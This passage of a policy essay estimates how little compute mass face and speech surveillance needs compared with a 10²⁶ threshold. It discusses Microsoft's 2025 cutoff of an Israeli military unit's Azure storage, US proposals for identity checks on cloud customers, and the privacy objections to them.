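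The police also have to compare each face with the faces on file. A recognition model typically turns a face into a list of about 500 numbers, and comparing two lists takes about 1,000 operations.

| Work over one year | Operations per image | Total operations | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a billion images a day into lists of numbers | 10¹⁰ | 3.65 × 10²¹ | 27,000 times |
| Comparing each with a watch list of a million people | 10⁹ | 3.65 × 10²⁰ | 270,000 times |
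| Comparing each with everyone in China, 1.4 billion people | 1.4 × 10¹² | 5.1 × 10²³ | 200 times |

Checking every face against the whole population is the most wasteful method, and it stays far below the threshold. Even if the model is ten times larger than assumed, this method is still 2,700 times below. A sensible engineer would use a search method that skips most of the comparisons.

The 10²⁶ threshold also counted only training, and all the work in the table uses a finished model. Training a face recognition model would fall far below the threshold anyway. If it takes 3 × 10¹⁰ operations an image, processing a billion images takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one three-millionth of the threshold.

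One H200 at full speed could do the first row's daily work in under three hours. Real systems run well below full speed and need other machines to store and move the pictures, but a national face recognition service would still need only a few advanced chips for this step. Chip controls therefore protect less against surveillance, because a police contractor could buy the chips from a single smuggler, or use older or Chinese ones.

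Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To cover the billion-face case, the government would have to set it at about 10²¹ operations, which one H200 at full speed reaches in 12 days. The rule would then also cover university laboratories, film studios and many small companies. Total compute is a reasonable sign that someone is building a very capable model, but it is almost useless for detecting surveillance.

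### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

The best-documented case of a cloud provider cutting off a government's surveillance involves Israel. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Lawfare, an American legal and security publication, identifies the unit as Unit 8200, Israel's elite intelligence arm.

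In May 2025, Microsoft announced that a review of its work for the Israeli defence ministry had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. After The Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) opened a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. The company's standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a September 2025 message to staff from the company's president, Brad Smith. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in such investigations. The company's records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the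 newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It continued to sell the ministry other products, including software and language translation. Microsoft acted 50 days after the report, whereas Thermo Fisher's withdrawal from Xinjiang became public 21 months after the main warning.

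A fifty-day response was still too slow to secure the recordings. The unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls in the Netherlands and seems to have moved them out of the country within days of the report, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, The Guardian's follow-up carried by the Irish Examiner. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered requests for comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data went. EFF asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive reply.

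Microsoft held the database itself, which gave it more control than any kit maker ever had. Yet the unit apparently lost little except some weeks of convenience and whatever it had built on Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft could have frozen the account on the day of the report, but it would have been acting on a newspaper article, and the unit might have needed the same account to warn people of rocket attacks. A contract could give the provider a narrower power to block bulk transfers during a review and leave ordinary use alone, though a defence ministry might well refuse to sign it.

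The amount of storage was a warning sign, like the twelve analysers in Xinjiang. At ordinary telephone quality, 8,000 terabytes holds about 280 million hours of audio, or roughly 50 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft could see the volume without listening to any calls. It could not be sure that the files were calls, because a defence ministry also stores drone footage and backups, but it could have asked what they were.

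This case would also have fallen below a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a speech model needs 10¹⁵ operations to transcribe an hour of sound, which is also an assumption, transcribing all the stored audio would take 2.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/360 of the threshold.

Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). The company's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, leaves the findings unchanged and lists improvements, including better reviews before Microsoft signs national security contracts, fresh checks when circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. Microsoft does not explain why, but employees with foreign clearances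 may know about projects they are not allowed to discuss with head office.

These changes are sensible, and several match what EFF and the State Department recommended for sellers of surveillance technology. The summary contains no test for when Microsoft would refuse a contract or commitment to have outsiders check the reviews.

### American rules for cloud customers

No American rule required Microsoft to act, and none of the government's proposed rules for cloud customers would have. The most detailed proposal is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). It responded to hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and then move to others, sometimes through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities.

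The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. If the department found a pattern of malicious hacking, it could have restricted or banned accounts for particular people or for customers in a whole country. Companies told the department that their practices varied, but that they normally asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment.

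The rule is almost certainly not in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, a timeline, ends with the close of public comments on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. The requirement to report on AI training came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still finish that part of the rule.

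A January 2026 draft bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have required cloud providers to verify foreign customers and tell the intelligence agencies about those linked to certain foreign entities (U.S. House of Representatives, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, 2026). In June, he and John Moolenaar announced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. American law generally forbids providers to disclose customers' content or records to the government, but the new bill would let them report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries, according to Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

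The sponsors describe the bill differently. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says it "will require" providers to protect their products by verifying who their users are. Gottheimer's office calls the reporting voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record, *Cloud Security Act* (2026), supports Gottheimer's description, since the bill's full title is about exceptions for notifying the government and does not mention identity checks. The House sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June.

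A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Under the bill, the department could require a licence before a provider rented chips to a police bureau on the Entity List. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), another law firm's note, reports that the bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy institute's brief, supports the bill but warns that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Bills that the present Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

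All these measures address hacking, military power or the race to build advanced AI. Moolenaar mentioned China's "surveillance ambitions", but a police force that photographs its own country's citizens is not attacking an American network, and identity checks alone would not reveal what it was doing. Microsoft, for example, knew that its customer was the Israeli defence ministry but had no account of what the ministry was storing.

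### The privacy objection

Identity checks on cloud customers would affect many people who have no connection to state surveillance. CDT (2024), an American digital rights group, noted that the Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on users who value the privacy and security of sensitive information. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, argued that collecting and sharing customers' details would create new privacy risks and still be ineffective. Some companies that answered the department's earlier consultation also said identity checks would be ineffective, because skilled hackers know how to get past them.

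As with AI models, exiles and dissidents have the most to lose. A Uyghur exile in Istanbul who rents a small server to publish the names of detainees has relatives whom the Xinjiang police can reach. A file linking his passport to the server endangers them, whether a hacker steals it or an employee sells it.

The Commerce Department replied that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with privacy law, which either did not protect the information in question or allowed an exemption. That addresses the legal objection but not the exile's concern. Egan and Heim have a better reply. They argue that their scheme requires no trade-off with privacy, because it would cover only customers above a high threshold and providers already know how much compute each customer uses. They are right about companies that rent thousands of chips, since such a company has a registered name and a large bill and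 loses little by proving who it is.

Their reply does not carry over to surveillance, because any threshold high enough to exempt the exile in Istanbul would also exempt surveillance customers. Limiting the questions to government end users, as EFF proposed for surveillance equipment, would also exempt him, and police forces and defence ministries have no privacy interest comparable to a dissident's. A provider could ask each government customer, and any contractor that runs a system for one, whose data it will store and under what legal authority it collected that data, then ask again when storage or use grows sharply. The Israeli ministry would have had to answer before Microsoft stored any calls.
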